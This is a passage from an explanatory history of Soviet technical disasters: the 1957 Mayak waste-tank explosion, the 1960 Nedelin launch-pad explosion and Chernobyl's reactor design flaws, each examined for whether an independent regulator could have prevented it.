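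The becquerel, the modern unit of radioactivity, is one decay per second. A petabecquerel (PBq) is a million billion becquerels, and the tank's 20 million curies equal 740 PBq. These units measure the amount of radioactive material, but the harm to a person depends on the dose, which is the energy the body absorbs. The gray, the unit of dose, is one joule per kilogram of tissue. The sievert adjusts the gray for the type of radiation, but the two are equal for nearly all the radiation from this accident. Older documents use the roentgen, which corresponds to about a hundredth of a gray. People receive two or three millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources, and about one gray within a few hours can make a person ill.

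About 90 percent of the 740 PBq fell within five kilometers of the tank. The remaining 74 PBq rose in a cloud about a kilometer high, which the wind carried north-northeast. Over ten or eleven hours, fallout from the cloud formed the East Urals Radioactive Trace, a strip about 300 kilometers long.

Scientists map the trace by its strontium-90, although this isotope and its decay product made up only about 5 percent of the radioactivity. Two thirds came from cerium-144 and its decay product, which mostly disappeared within a few years. Strontium-90 has a half-life of almost 29 years, and the body stores it in bone because it resembles calcium. Scientists draw the outer boundary at a tenth of a curie of strontium-90 per square kilometer, about twice the level that fallout from weapons tests had left everywhere by then. That boundary enclosed 23,000 square kilometers, 217 settlements and about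 270,000 people. Officials treated two curies per square kilometer as the most that people could safely live with, and about 1,000 square kilometers exceeded it. Near the plant, contamination reached roughly 2,000 times that limit.

### Soldiers, prisoners and clean-up workers

The cloud first crossed the plant's grounds. Василенко, Аладова and colleagues (2019), in *Авария 1957 года*, used Mayak's archives to count the people in its path: about 5,100, of whom 3,115 were military construction troops, 1,002 were prisoners in a labor camp, 730 were guards and only 228 were shift workers at the plants. The barracks and the camp stood 3 to 3.5 kilometers from the tank. Radiation there measured 15 to 18 roentgens an hour the next day, when the plant finished moving everyone out.

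The soldiers and prisoners had no dosimeters, so researchers later reconstructed their doses from radiation readings, time spent outdoors and the shielding from buildings. Василенко and colleagues put the total at 457,000 person-roentgens. That is an average of about 94 roentgens, or 0.9 gray, for each of the 4,847 soldiers and prisoners, which is close to the level that causes radiation sickness. When the Soviet Union first admitted the explosion, in June 1989, the official news agency Tass said there had been no casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

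Over the next two years about 38,500 people took part in the clean-up, including those caught in the cloud. They covered the area around the tank with a meter or two of clean soil, scraped the roads and washed the roofs, while Mayak went on making plutonium. Soviet norms from 1954 limited a nuclear worker to 15 roentgens a year, or 0.05 a day, and allowed 25 a year in an accident. Minsredmash issued an order allowing 0.8 roentgens a day at the most contaminated plants, so a worker there could reach 25 in about a month. Workers who reached 25 had to spend three months in clean conditions before they could return. About 10,500 people received 25 to 30 roentgens, and some received as many as 100. These records leave out some exposure, because workers crossed contaminated ground before picking up their dosimeters.

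People on the site received about 820,000 person-roentgens in total. The public received about a third as much, based on Ondrejcsik and Vass's average doses of 120 millisieverts for the 10,730 people who eventually had to move and 5 millisieverts for the 260,000 who stayed. Cochran and colleagues use a rule of thumb of one fatal cancer per 1,000 person-rem (in this case almost the same as person-roentgens). By that rule, the on-site doses would eventually cause about 800 deaths, or perhaps half as many by the risk factors that radiation-protection bodies now use. Nobody has counted such deaths, and the rule is uncertain at low doses, but these estimates suggest that soldiers, prisoners and workers suffered most of the harm.

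### The villages

Authorities moved villagers out in stages, and Сойфер and colleagues estimated the average dose people had received by the time they left.

| Time after the explosion | People moved | Villages | Average dose before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–14 days | about 1,100 | 3 | 0.57 sievert |
| About 250 days | 2,280 | 7 | 0.17 sievert |
| 330–670 days | about 7,300 | 12 | 0.06 sievert |

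Accounts differ on how many people were evacuated. Estimates for the first three villages, Berdyanish, Satlykovo and Galikaeva, range from 600 to 1,900. Some accounts give 8,300 for the last wave, but 7,300 fits better with the usual total of about 10,700.

Moving the first villages spared people a much larger dose from the fresh fallout. The later moves did little good because the villagers had already received almost their whole dose, much of it from food. For three to six months they ate without restriction from the 1957 harvest, which had lain in the open or under poor cover as the cloud passed. Before the accident, the only laboratory in the two affected provinces that could measure radioactivity in food belonged to Mayak. Officials did not set limits for strontium-90 in the diet until May 1958. Researchers who later reviewed the evacuation concluded that moving people so late had mainly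 made them poorer.

### What the health studies found

Doctors who examined villagers in the first months found no acute radiation sickness. They did find lower counts of white blood cells and platelets, which returned to normal within three to five years.

Cancer takes longer to appear, and the evidence on it comes from a cohort of about 21,400 people whom the Urals Research Center for Radiation Medicine in Chelyabinsk has followed over time. They came from 33 villages, 19 that the authorities moved and 14 that stayed. The researchers estimated each person's dose from where they had lived and when. The average dose was 0.028 gray to the stomach, which stands in for most soft tissue, and 0.078 gray to the bone marrow, where strontium does more damage. The highest doses were 0.6 gray to the stomach and 1.9 gray to the marrow.

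An earlier analysis of 14,589 people through 1987 compared the exposed villagers with unexposed neighbors. The exposed group had a higher death rate from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and lymph), but the rate did not rise clearly with dose, so something other than radiation might have explained the difference. The later studies instead compared people within the cohort who had received different doses, which removes many of the differences between districts.

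This time the rate did rise with dose. Deaths from solid cancer through 2006 increased by 6.7 percent per 100 milligrays (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 14.1 percent), allowing ten years for a cancer to develop. The researchers attributed 26 of the 1,039 deaths to the accident. New cases of solid cancer through 2009 increased by 4.9 percent per 100 milligrays (90 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 10 percent), and the researchers attributed 27 of the 1,426 cases to the accident. Naseer's figure of 49 to 55 excess deaths is about twice the number the cohort supports.

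Both intervals extend almost to zero, so they come close to including an effect too small to matter. Only 6 percent of the cohort received more than 100 milligrays, and in the analysis of deaths the upward slope depends entirely on the group with the highest dose. By 2006 the researchers had lost track of 16 percent of the cohort, and another 19 percent had moved away. Their estimates of individual doses could easily be off by a factor of two or more. However, the villagers along the Techa, who were exposed mostly through the river, show almost the same increase per unit of dose. Radiation probably caused some cancers in the cohort, and the number is probably in the tens.

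That estimate leaves out most of the people on the site. Василенко and colleagues report that the plant's dose records for some 13,500 construction workers existed only on paper, and that some of the people exposed to the cloud have no recorded dose, measured or calculated. A follow-up of the conscripts and prisoners would have been the best test of the explosion's health effects. The villagers are a poor substitute because their doses were much lower.

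New evidence may be slow to come. Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl (2025) report in *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* that the US Department of Energy ended its long-running support for joint studies with Russian scientists after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both sides agreed to finish five projects, all on the Techa villages, Mayak's workers or a tissue archive. Researchers presented results for the 1957 cohort at a workshop in Vienna in 2024, and the program's remaining papers are appearing in a scientific journal, but Rühm and colleagues give no new risk estimate for the people of the trace.

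### Could an inspector have prevented it?

The published accounts mention no binding rule on how hot a waste tank could get or what the plant had to do when cooling stopped. The 1954 norms limited workers' doses, and the general regulations for nuclear power plants came sixteen years after the explosion. The tank's design called for cooling and working instruments, but these requirements were not binding because the plant could waive them with its own calculation.

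Apparently nobody outside Minsredmash could stop the work either. The Ministry of Health's doctors had no say over waste tanks, and the general industrial inspectorate probably never entered the plant. As far as anyone knows, no outsider checked the plant's calculation that the tank did not need cooling.

There are good reasons to doubt that an inspector with the power to intervene would have understood the danger. According to Naseer, nobody in the West ever used the acetate process, so foreign experience would not have helped. Soviet nuclear safety specialists at the time worked on reactors and radiation, and one of them might have accepted an assurance from Mayak's chemists, who knew the waste far better. Kabakchi and colleagues did not publish their experiments until 38 years after the accident.

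But the underlying chemistry was old. Explosives makers had mixed nitrates with carbon compounds for centuries, and ammonium nitrate had caused disasters at Oppau, Germany, in 1921 and in Texas City in 1947. Kabakchi and colleagues cite a 1960 Soviet textbook on explosives that gives the temperatures at which such mixtures react. They heated and weighed small samples themselves, which they call a relatively simple experiment. They argue that designers could use such tests to work out the consequences of an accident before a plant opens. If an inspector had asked for the evidence behind the plant's calculation, somebody might have run such a test.

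An inspector did not need to know the chemistry, though. Boiler inspectors had long understood that nobody should run a heated vessel without a working thermometer or water gauge, and the general industrial inspectorate employed boiler inspectors in 1957. Enforcing that rule at tank 14 would have been enough. Without readings, the plant could not check its calculation, and a working thermometer would have exposed the mistake weeks or months before the salts were dry.

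Getting the plant to act would have been harder. The waste would have kept heating itself even if work on the tank had stopped, so someone would have had to add water, restore the cooling or pump the waste elsewhere. All of these would have meant handling more contaminated water than the plant could treat, so Mayak would have had to expand its treatment works or separate plutonium more slowly until it had. To insist on that, an inspector would have needed the authority to overrule Minsredmash on the production of material for nuclear weapons, and in 1957 nobody below the country's leadership had it.

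## The 1960 launch-pad explosion at Baikonur

Specialists at Mayak had convinced themselves that their waste was safe without cooling, but nobody at Baikonur could have believed the R-16 was safe. Its designers had chosen two poisonous propellants, the fuel UDMH (unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine) and nitric acid to burn it, that catch fire on contact with each other. Engineers call such a pair hypergolic. An engine that uses one needs no igniter, only valves that let the two liquids meet, but a leak that brings them together can also start a fire.

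The armed forces accepted these drawbacks because they wanted missiles that could launch quickly. The older R-7 burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews could fuel it only shortly before launch, and an enemy could destroy it while they worked. According to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*, an R-16 could stay fueled for a few days at a time, long enough to keep it on alert in a crisis.

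Thin membranes kept the propellants in the missile's tanks and out of the engine pipes. Before launch, small explosive charges burst the membranes. The crew then had about two days to launch the missile, because the acid in the propellants ate away the seals in its pumps and valves.

RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, which the journalist Anatoly Zak pieced together from documents and eyewitness accounts, reports that the launch team had no procedure for draining the first R-16 once it was fueled. Even if they had improvised one, the acid would have left the missile unfit for another attempt. Whoever ordered the fueling was therefore committing the program to launch the missile within days or lose it.

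### The 7 November deadline

Nedelin wanted the R-16 to fly before 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), which draws on the memoirs of the rocket designer Boris Chertok, says the first launch had been planned for July 1961 and work was ahead of schedule when Nedelin moved the date up by about eight months. Chertok worked for Sergei Korolev, Mikhail Yangel's rival, so he was not an impartial judge of Yangel's project, but others also describe a rush. The Washington Post (1965) passed on a British report of a hurried test before the anniversary, based on information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West. Penkovsky wrongly thought the missile was nuclear-powered.

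The hurry also had a military motive. James Oberg (1990), in *Disaster at the Cosmodrome*, counted only four R-7s that ever went on duty as weapons. Siddiqi (2000), in *Challenge to Apollo*, adds that Nikita Khrushchev had just told the United Nations that his country was producing rockets "like sausages from a machine". This was untrue of intercontinental missiles, which the R-16 was supposed to let the country produce in large numbers.

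Yangel sent the first missile to Baikonur in September with many technical problems unsolved. Testers started work on it on 26 September and kept finding faults from the first day. On 3 October the State Commission reviewed the results and set the launch for 23 October. The brand-new flight control system caused the most trouble, and the testers did not finish with it until the evening of 20 October.

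### Fueling, and the failures of 23 October

Crews took the missile to the pad on the morning of 21 October, checked it for two days without serious trouble, and fueled it on 23 October.

Everyone without a job at the pad was required to leave before fueling, but about 150 people stayed, including Marshal Nedelin and Yangel. Major General Konstantin Gerchik, who commanded the test range, and Lieutenant Colonel R. M. Grigoryants, who led the directorate testing the R-16, were in a position to enforce the rule. Both were Nedelin's subordinates, and Gerchik was also one of his deputies on the State Commission. Neither made Nedelin leave, and they could hardly send others away while he was breaking the same rule.

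Around this time, the crew found a leak of about 145 drops a minute. The technical managers decided this was acceptable as long as soldiers from a chemical unit kept it under control.

Technicians then sent a command to burst the membranes in the second stage's oxidizer line, but a wiring fault in the control panel burst those in the first stage's fuel line instead, which started the two-day limit for launching the missile. Minutes later, explosive charges on the valves of one first-stage engine went off without a command. Then a current distributor that supplied power to the missile failed.

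According to Gerchik, his team proposed draining the missile and taking it off the pad, but his superiors refused. Some accounts have Nedelin shouting that a nuclear war would leave no chance for such things. *Mishaps of the Space Age*, on the website of the American television series NOVA, also says that Nedelin refused to drain the missile as workers suggested. Gerchik was responsible for the range, so he had a reason to remember objecting, but the refusal fits everything else that happened that day.

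The consequences of a stand-down are less clear. Joe Yoon (2004), in *Nedelin Disaster*, an article on an aerospace website, estimates that draining the missile would have caused a delay of at least several hours. If the missile could not be used again, however, a stand-down would have meant losing it and almost certainly missing the anniversary launch. Pumping out tons of acid without a procedure would also have endangered the crews.

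Instead, the State Commission ordered repairs on the fully fueled missile. The countdown stopped at around six in the evening so that the team could replace the valves and the distributor. In 1989, the magazine Ogonyok published the first article on the accident in the official Soviet press. It said that workers had removed hatches and welded on the fueled rocket. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster* reported that Ogonyok called this "one of the gravest violations of safety precautions".

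### How the second stage fired

On the morning of 24 October, the managers resumed launch preparations. Because the control panel had burst the wrong membranes, engineers switched to separate power sources for the remaining ones. As the launch approached, members of the State Commission gathered on the wooden terrace of an observation post 800 meters away.

Then the managers announced another delay of 30 minutes, and Nedelin demanded a car to the pad "to figure out what's going on". At least two calls had come from the Kremlin that day, possibly from Khrushchev himself, asking when the R-16 would fly. Gerchik sent for a chair, and Nedelin sat down 15 to 20 meters from the missile. Many subordinates followed him. When people suggested that he leave, he reportedly answered, "What's there to be afraid of? Am I not an officer?" His close associates later defended his presence there as dedication,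 while other veterans said he distracted the crew and made the pad less safe.

By then the crew were carrying out several tests and launch operations at once. According to one account, the only rough draft of the missile's electrical diagram was missing from the pad because the guards had refused to admit the engineer carrying it. If so, the range was able to keep out people without rank.

The second-stage engine should have had neither power nor propellant while the rocket was on the ground. By early evening, however, the crew had switched on the batteries in both stages ahead of time, apparently because they worried about how the batteries would work in the cold. They had also burst the second stage's membranes, so only a single valve held the propellants back from the engine.

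A sequencer controlled that valve, moving through a series of positions to switch on the missile's systems one after another. After a round of tests, somebody had left it in its post-launch position. Men in the command bunker noticed this when the batteries were already on. In his memoirs, Khrushchev's son Sergei quotes a witness who heard someone ask whether to move the sequencer to zero and someone else reply, "Go ahead."

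The sequencer passed through the step that opened the valve on its way back to zero. The designers had included this step as a backup in case the main system failed to start the second stage in flight. The step would have had no effect if the batteries had been off. Siddiqi notes that the control system also had no circuit to stop a stray command from reaching the second stage.

The engine fired at 18:45, about half an hour before the planned launch. Its flame burned through the first-stage tank directly below, and the whole missile exploded. Zak estimates that 250 people were around the missile, and Siddiqi puts the number near 200. The fireball reached up to 120 meters across. A fence around the pad blocked people who ran, and others got stuck in fresh tar that melted under them. Some jumped into pits near the pad and suffocated in the fumes.

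Yangel survived because a general had taken him away for a cigarette a few minutes before the explosion. According to Chertok, two engineers, Iosifiyan and Bogomolov, went along hoping to persuade Yangel to postpone the launch again. Both were senior men, and they apparently thought talking to him privately was their best chance of stopping it.

Early accounts gave other triggers. Oberg, following Ogonyok, thought a technician had probably plugged a first-stage cable into the second stage's socket. The sequencer explanation is better supported because it also appears in the official investigation.

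### How many people died

The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and did not mention the other victims, so for decades outsiders had only rumors about the death toll. The figures cited today come from different sources.

| Deaths | Origin |
|---|---|
| 74 | The test range's list of 27–28 October 1960, with 57 military and 17 civilian dead |
| 78 | A state commission's report in 1994, which added 4 deaths in hospital to the 74 |
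| 92 | The 74, plus 16 of the 49 injured who died within months, plus 2 soldiers whose bodies lay outside the pad's perimeter |
| About 94 | Oberg's count of 54 names at the memorial, plus some 40 bodies that went home for burial |
| 122 | Yoon's estimate, the 74 plus 48 who died over the following weeks |
| 126 | Chertok's memoirs, which Siddiqi follows |

In 2024, Russia's Emergencies Ministry still gave 78 as the official death toll, with Chertok's 126 in brackets. The counts of 78 and 92 start from the same list and differ mainly over how many of the injured died. The count of 78 includes only 4 deaths among 49 people with severe burns and acid poisoning, which seems low, so 92 is more believable. Oberg's figure is also within two of 92, although a guide at Baikonur gave him the 40 only tentatively.

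The figure of 122 deaths looks like a mistake. It is almost exactly the sum of the dead and all 49 injured, and one of the injured, Gerchik, lived to describe the accident. Chertok's figure of 126 is harder to dismiss, because the site was in chaos and the range compiled its list of the dead in a few days. Zak reports that 84 soldiers and officers were buried in the mass grave at Baikonur, which is more than all the military dead in the documented total, but Oberg found only 54 names there. The safest conclusion is that at least 90 people died and that the total may have passed 100.

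### Brezhnev's commission

Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state, to investigate, and Brezhnev reached the pad on the morning of 25 October. Eight officials worked with him, including Andrei Grechko, first deputy minister of defence; Dmitry Ustinov, head of the Military-Industrial Commission; and Ivan Serbin, who ran the defence technology department of the Party's Central Committee.

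Four of the eight commission members headed organizations with a direct stake in the R-16, so the inquiry was not independent of the missile program. Konstantin Rudnev ran the State Committee for Defence Technology. His deputy, Lev Grishin, had been a deputy chairman of the R-16's State Commission and was dying in hospital. Valery Kalmykov's committee for radio-electronics also had an official on the State Commission. Georgy Tyulin and G. Tabakov directed institutes that Siddiqi lists among the missile's major contributors. Siddiqi describes a separate commission under Yangel himself, probably a technical panel that worked alongside Brezhnev's.

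Even so, the commission criticized the test managers for being too confident that such a complex missile would perform safely and for making decisions without thorough analysis. It found that the direct cause was a design fault in the control system that earlier tests had not revealed, and that resetting the sequencer before switching on the batteries would have prevented the fire. Yoon adds that the report blamed the high death toll on people who ignored the safety procedures or failed to enforce them.

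Brezhnev told the staff at Baikonur that the commission did not intend to punish anybody, because "all guilty had been punished already". There is a good case for such leniency, because witnesses who fear prison hide their mistakes. A control-system engineer who expected a trial would have had good reason to keep quiet about the missing circuit. Many of the men who made the decisions were also already dead.

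The commission's recommendations were weaker than its findings. It asked for more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch operations, and better safety measures. It also wanted the pad repaired in 10 to 15 days and test flights resumed in November, which would have put the program under the same kind of pressure again. The R-16 did not fly until February 1961. None of the recommendations that Zak reports would have put an officer who did not answer to the chairman of the State Commission in charge of enforcing the evacuation rule.

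### Who could have cleared the pad

Unlike Mayak, Baikonur had a rule that would have saved many lives. It required everyone without a task to leave before fueling, but nobody enforced it, so it was not binding. There were no rules for other dangers, most importantly for handling a fueled missile that could not fly.

No outsider had a say in the test. All 18 members of the State Commission came from the armed forces or the defence industry, including some from Minsredmash, and Khrushchev had personally signed the list of members. Members shared the danger they put others in, and at least four died. This suggests that they misjudged the risk or had got used to it, rather than that they did not care.

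An inspector could have seen without special knowledge that 250 people should not stand around a leaking missile full of hypergolic propellants. But an outside expert would probably have missed the fault in the control system, since the missile's own engineers had missed it in every test.

A regulator who enforced only the evacuation rule would not have stopped the engine from firing. The technicians making repairs would still have been on the gantry, and some of them would have died. Other victims did not need to be at the pad. Lieutenant Colonel Yevgeny Ostashev, who was in charge of testing Korolev's R-7, died because he had come to get Nedelin's signature on paperwork for a different launch site.

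A regulator with the power to approve the first fueling could have done more by withholding approval until the team had a tested way to drain the missile. Being able to drain it would have removed the main reason for repairing it with its tanks full. Writing and testing the procedure might have taken weeks or months, so the program would have missed its November anniversary launch, but it probably would still have met the original July 1961 deadline.

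It is harder to say whether anybody could have used such a power against Nedelin. *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015), a historical analysis based on interviews and documents, traces the accident to a systemic flaw in safety management and names cultural and political influences as its primary causes. On this reading, which is close to the symptom view, a Soviet inspector would have given way to a marshal with the Kremlin on the telephone, as Gerchik did.

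This explanation looks less complete when the R-16 is compared with the Vostok project. On 7 September 1960, less than seven weeks before the explosion, Korolev and ten other specialists signed a document on the spacecraft that would carry the first cosmonaut. It devoted a whole section to safety measures and backups for each major system. The signatories insisted that the missile industry's usual management practices were no longer adequate, because failure was unacceptable. Two of them, Valentin Glushko and Viktor Kuznetsov, also sat on the R-16's State Commission, and Nedelin chaired the commission for both projects. Some of the same people, in the same political system, planned much more carefully when a cosmonaut's life and the country's prestige were at stake. Caution was possible in that system, but it required a reason that the leadership cared about.

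There is no sign that Khrushchev ordered anyone to break the rules. The calls were about when the missile would fly, and nothing shows that the Kremlin knew crews were repairing it while it was fully fueled. A regulator that reported directly to Moscow might have been able to tell the leadership what Marshal Nedelin had not told them. This is speculation, since no such body existed, but the chain of command gave Gerchik no way to bypass Nedelin.

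### The fires of 1963 and 1980

Baikonur had another fatal accident exactly three years later, on 24 October 1963, when a fire broke out in an underground silo for the R-9, an intercontinental missile from Korolev's bureau that used liquid oxygen. By the usual account, oxygen had leaked into the silo's air, a spark started the fire, and seven or eight men died. Baikonur has since stopped launching on 24 October, and the Emergencies Ministry reported in 2019 that workers and residents gather every year on that day to mourn the dead of both accidents.

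The silo fire did not repeat the worst mistake of 1960, when a crowd of officials and spectators stood beside the missile. Commanders may have learned to keep people away, although a cramped silo has little room for visitors. But the crew was again working close to leaked propellant, and if anyone checked the air in the silo, the check did not keep them out.

The accident of 18 March 1980 is a better test because it happened on an open pad during fueling. A Vostok-2M rocket carrying a satellite exploded at Plesetsk, a military launch site in northern Russia, two and a quarter hours before its planned launch. The fire killed 48 people and injured 87, so at least 135 were nearby, almost as many as had stayed for the fueling of the R-16 in 1960.

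This suggests that the military still accepted having well over a hundred people around a rocket while its tanks were filling, the exposure that had made the 1960 explosion so deadly. It does not prove that anybody broke an evacuation rule, because fueling that rocket took a large crew and most of the victims may have had work to do. The Vostok-2M was also a routine vehicle, with a single failure in flight in 16 years, and there is no sign that a marshal was rushing the launch.

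The first inquiry, run by the program's own investigators, blamed the launch crew for the fire. After a similar fault on another rocket in 1981, engineers instead traced the trouble to filters in the line for hydrogen peroxide, which drove the rocket's pumps. The solder in the filters contained lead, which makes peroxide break down and release heat and oxygen. The crew could not have recognized the defect.

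## Chernobyl: safety rules that the regulator could not enforce

The first inquiry at Plesetsk blamed a launch crew for a defect the crew could not have recognized, and in 1986 Soviet officials did much the same to the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor. But unlike Mayak and the rocket sites, Chernobyl was covered by nuclear safety regulations, in force since 1975, and supervised by a state committee outside Minsredmash, Gosatomenergonadzor, which had overseen reactors since July 1983. The accident is therefore a test of whether having written rules and a regulator is enough.

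### How an emergency shutdown could destroy the reactor

The RBMK used graphite to slow neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium, and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed neutrons, which held back the chain reaction. When some of the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons because it is much less dense, so the power rose and boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles. In most Western reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the reaction.

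People can control a reactor only because a small share of the neutrons, well under one percent, appear seconds late. While the reaction depends on these delayed neutrons, its power changes slowly enough for staff and machines to respond. If something boosts the reaction by more than that share, the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The RBMK's designers calculated that losing all the cooling water would at first boost the reaction by twice that share, and that the reactor would then shut itself down. According to calculations made in 1980, 1985 and 1987, the boost would be five times that share and the reactor would not shut itself down.

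The effect of steam changed as the fuel aged. In a new RBMK, which had about 200 extra absorbers in its core, steam slightly weakened the reaction. Operators removed the absorbers as the fuel burned. When only 32 were left in Leningrad's first reactor, the boost to the reaction from losing the water reached 5.1 times the share of delayed neutrons.

The control rods had a separate fault. Each had a neutron-absorbing section with a graphite section hanging below it, which kept water out of the channel while the rod was up. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-meter core, with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power there rose until the absorbing section arrived. Specialists call this the positive scram effect (a scram is an emergency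 shutdown). A rod took 18 seconds to insert fully.

The effect of an emergency shutdown depended on how many control rods were withdrawn from the core. Operators tracked this with the reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. According to a study that Shteynberg's commission cites, a shutdown worked well at a margin of 30, did little for the first six seconds at 15, and strengthened the reaction for the first eight seconds at 7. The margin was about 8 when the reactor exploded.

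That night the staff were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it spun down after a loss of outside electricity. They had planned to run the reactor at 700 megawatts of heat, about a fifth of full power. At 00:28 on 26 April the power fell almost to zero while an operator was switching between control systems. The crew pulled out more control rods but could only bring the power back to 200 megawatts. The test began at 01:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Instruments recorded a power surge within three seconds. Within nine seconds the fuel channels were bursting, and the rods were about halfway down.

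### The rules that the design broke

Soviet regulations covered most of this. Shteynberg's commission compared the fourth reactor with the nuclear safety regulations of 1974 and found that the design broke nine of their articles. It also broke similar articles in the general regulations of 1973. The most important were these:

| What the regulations required | What the RBMK did |
|---|---|
| If rising power could strengthen the reaction, designers had to prove the reactor safe in all conditions | Steam strengthened the reaction, and the designers had no calculations for power below half |
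| Alarms had to sound as important measurements neared their limits | No alarm or automatic shutdown was tied to the reactivity margin |
| The control system had to stop the chain reaction reliably and swiftly | The rods could speed the reaction up at first |
| The reactor needed a fast emergency system | Emergency rods were as slow as all the others, at 18 to 21 seconds |
| No part of the core could sustain a reaction of its own after a shutdown | Most rods had five meters of absorber in a seven-meter core |
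| An emergency shutdown normally had to run to completion | The system usually lowered the power in steps, to keep the plant supplying the grid |

The rule on rising power did not forbid a reactor like the RBMK. It described the opposite behavior as "desirable" and required designers who could not achieve it to prove that the reactor was safe. Such a rule needs someone other than the designer to read the proof, or notice that it is missing. Nobody had analyzed the reactor at low power, where it exploded, and no document forbade running it there.

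The designers' 1965 draft was closer to compliance than the final design. The draft had absorbers as long as the core and set aside 68 rods for emergencies. The final design had shorter absorbers and 21 emergency rods, later increased to 24.

Containment was a weaker example of an unenforced rule. The 1973 regulations let designers leave some of the cooling pipes outside sealed buildings if a break would not endanger the public. The designers estimated that a break would give a child's thyroid a dose of 21 millisieverts, which they considered acceptable. They did not consider a rupture of the reactor itself, although the space around the core could withstand the bursting of only about two of the nearly 1,700 fuel channels. The commission would not say that a sealed building would have greatly reduced the consequences, because nobody had done serious research on the question.

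### How the design won approval anyway

A Minsredmash council approved the RBMK's technical design in October 1967, and nobody reworked it for later reactors. The safety regulations came six or seven years later. The nuclear safety inspectorate was supposed to authorize any departures from them that the designers listed.

The safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors listed no departures from the safety rules, although the design had some. As a result, nobody had to devise measures to make up for them, and the people who wrote the operating instructions worked from a description that did not match the real reactors. All three supervisory bodies had approved the report by May 1975, but a resolution did not confirm that the new regulations applied to these reactors until 2 July.

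The Council of Ministers approved the technical design on 1 December 1975, one day after a serious accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad.

### Warnings from 1975 to 1984

The official cause of the Leningrad accident was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. Minsredmash's own experts can hardly have believed this was the only cause, because the commission the ministry set up in May 1976 concentrated on how steam strengthened the reaction. The Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster emergency system. The commission asked it and the design institute for more calculations. Engineers installed a fast system, which inserts its rods in 2.5 seconds, only after Chernobyl.

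The Leningrad staff, like Chernobyl's a decade later, had been running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods. Nobody told the managers of the other plants what had really gone wrong. The ministry responded in 1976 by ordering richer fuel, but as that fuel aged, the steam effect returned to nearly its old strength. In 1977 the chief designer proposed that an emergency signal also send short rods into the bottom of the core, where the other rods raised the power. The proposal was never adopted at most plants, including at Chernobyl's fourth reactor.

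In 1982 fuel failed in Chernobyl's first reactor. The IAEA group considers this accident and the one at Leningrad evidence of major weaknesses in the reactor type, and says the accidents led to very limited changes at most.

In *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, a secret memorandum written for the KGB in May, Samoilov (1983) called Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl the country's most dangerous nuclear plants. He was concerned about a break in a main cooling pipe. The older reactors had no system to flood the core, and the RBMK's design made it practically impossible to add a protective shell. He expected a different accident from the one that happened, and did not mention the steam effect or the control rods. An inspector acting on the memorandum would have demanded emergency cooling, which would not have stopped the power surge of 1986.

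Few inspectors would have seen such a memorandum. According to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site that drew on the security service's archives, the KGB sent its warnings about Chernobyl to the Communist Party, not to the ministry or specialists.

The most precise warning came at the end of 1983, when physicists measured the rod effect while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They also found it during the start-up of Chernobyl's fourth reactor, the one that later exploded. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute wrote that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might strengthen the reaction, and that it expected a fuller analysis to find other dangerous situations. It wanted new rods and, until they were ready, a limit on how many rods operators could fully raise.

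In February 1984 the design institute told all RBMK plants that it intended to impose such a limit. Crews would be allowed to fully raise no more than 150 of the 211 rods and would have to keep the others at least half a meter inside the core. Nobody added the limit to the operating procedures. It would have been a poor substitute for new rods anyway. Shteynberg's commission calculated that a crew could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods, less than the Chernobyl reactor had when it exploded. The IAEA group thinks people let the matter drop because they believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

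### What Gosatomenergonadzor could and could not do

Gosatomenergonadzor was only a few months old when the physicists measured the rod effect. According to Shteynberg's commission, the nuclear safety inspectorate remained part of Minsredmash until 1984, so the transfer of its duties probably took time. In December 1983 the fourth reactor went into service with a known fault in its emergency shutdown and without the turbine test that should have been part of its commissioning. The new committee either accepted this or could not prevent it.

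The regulator could inspect plants and report what it found. Russian Life, an American magazine, says in *The State Secret* (2016) that two of the regulator's inspectors, Yevgeny Simonov and Yuri Laushkin, began issuing citations at Chernobyl in 1983. They reported that the reactor type had a huge number of problems and that a serious accident would happen sooner or later. The magazine does not quote the citations, so it is hard to say whether the inspectors had identified the faults that mattered. But the claim is plausible, since Yadrikhinsky, who worked out the designers' violations after the accident, was also an inspector there. The magazine also quotes the historian David Marples, who wrote that scientists at the Kurchatov Institute raised concerns in the early 1970s and that at least one official lost his job for raising them.

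The committee had little power to make anyone fix the violations it cited. Shteynberg's commission wrote in 1991 that Soviet nuclear regulators had no legal basis, no economic means of control, and too few people and too little money. The country had no law on nuclear power. The commission did not consider the committee independent either, because it belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity. The committee was outside Minsredmash but still tied to the government's production plans. The commission described the result as "finicky supervision" of the plants, without control over the reactor designs they were given to run.

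The turbine test shows how little the regulator's consent mattered. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the plant sent the regulator the test plan in January 1986, got no reply, and took the silence as approval. But the regulations did not require the plant to ask for approval. Shteynberg's commission thought the regulations should have required it, because the test changed the power supply to essential systems and interfered with protective systems.

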